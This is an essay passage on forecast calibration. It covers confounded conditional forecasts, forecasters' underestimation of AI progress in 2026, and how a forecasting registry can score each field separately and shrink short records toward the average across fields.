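Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose chemists add a stabiliser only to fragile enzyme variants. Half of these pass the heat test, but only 30% would have passed without the stabiliser. The sturdy variants get no stabiliser, and 80% pass. A model that does not know which variants are fragile would be calibrated if it gave a 50% chance of passing with the stabiliser and an 80% chance without it. A chemist might conclude that the stabiliser does harm, even though it raises a fragile variant's chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

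Laboratories can solve this problem by randomly choosing which variants get the stabiliser. Nobody can do that with elections, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the result changes. Alexander considers this useful preliminary evidence, although real events are harder to forecast than a game.

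### Why AI progress surprised good forecasters

Alexander calls AI progress a forecasting anomaly because methods that work in other fields have repeatedly underestimated it. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

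The log score for that 5% forecast is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. If no AI had solved a Millennium Problem by the end of the year, the score would have been 0.05. In a record of 100 forecasts, the difference raises the average log score by about 0.03, which is nearly as large as the enzyme model's lead over a forecaster who always said 40%.

But the miss does not prove that 5% was the wrong forecast. If 20 unrelated events each have a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens. If a rival forecaster had given this event 50%, the likelihood ratio in the rival's favour would be only 10. Even a rival who had been certain it would happen would only just reach the threshold of 20. People also pay more attention to a 5% forecast when the event happens, so a fair test has to include all the other 5% forecasts.

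Other forecasts suggest that this was more than bad luck. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September, it had scored 94%. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

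These misses are related, because faster progress than expected would make all the forecasts too low at once. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent misses. Alexander also says that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI. Todd says that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by late 2026, so the errors do not extend to every question about AI.

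A good record of predicting AI's technical progress may not carry over to predicting its social effects either. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early set of predictions about AI, the technical predictions mostly held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not (Nardo, 2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*). "AI" is therefore too broad a category for a single record, and "biology" probably is too.

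### Keeping a separate record for each field

Defenders of a registry can respond by scoring each field separately and asking users to trust the model only on questions like those already scored. The registry should define the fields before the results arrive, because a custodian could otherwise choose definitions that favor the model. The definitions should specify the type of question as well as the subject. CUSP suggests that "Which approach will work?" and "Will it work by December?" need separate records, even for the same research.

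Narrow fields make each record more relevant but also shorter. If a verdict takes 300 independent predictions, ten fields need 3,000. A registry can get more from a short record by combining it with what it knows about other fields. Suppose that, across many fields, events given 80% happen 80% of the time on average, but the true frequency varies between fields with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a new field, only five of the first ten events given 80% happen. Luck alone has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/10, or 0.016, so the registry should give the new results a weight of

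0.10² / (0.10² + 0.016) = 0.38.

The observed frequency is 30 points below 80%, and 0.38 × 30 is about 12, so for now users should read the model's 80% in this field as about 68%. The field's own record will get more weight as more results arrive.

The same calculation indicates how much to trust the model in a field with no settled questions. When the model says 80%, the best estimate of the true frequency is still 80%, but it could easily be as low as 60%. This assumes that the new field resembles the tested fields about as closely as they resemble each other. The error could be larger if fields whose questions settle slowly differ systematically from those whose questions settle quickly.

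Human experts could help decide which questions are alike. In SciPredict, experts rated how predictable each result was, and their ratings sorted the models' answers better than the models' own ratings did. A registry could ask independent experts to rate every question before its outcome is known, then publish the model's calibration separately for each rating. A customer with a new question could have it rated the same way and look up the model's calibration on questions with that rating.

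Registries can also show how calibration changes as forecasts look further ahead. In its original design, ForecastBench asked each dataset question at eight time horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. If a model's errors grow steadily between 7 and 180 days, users have good reason to doubt its ten-year forecasts long before those can be scored. If the errors stay small, that is some evidence for the longer forecasts, but a slow change that hardly matters over six months may still make them wrong.
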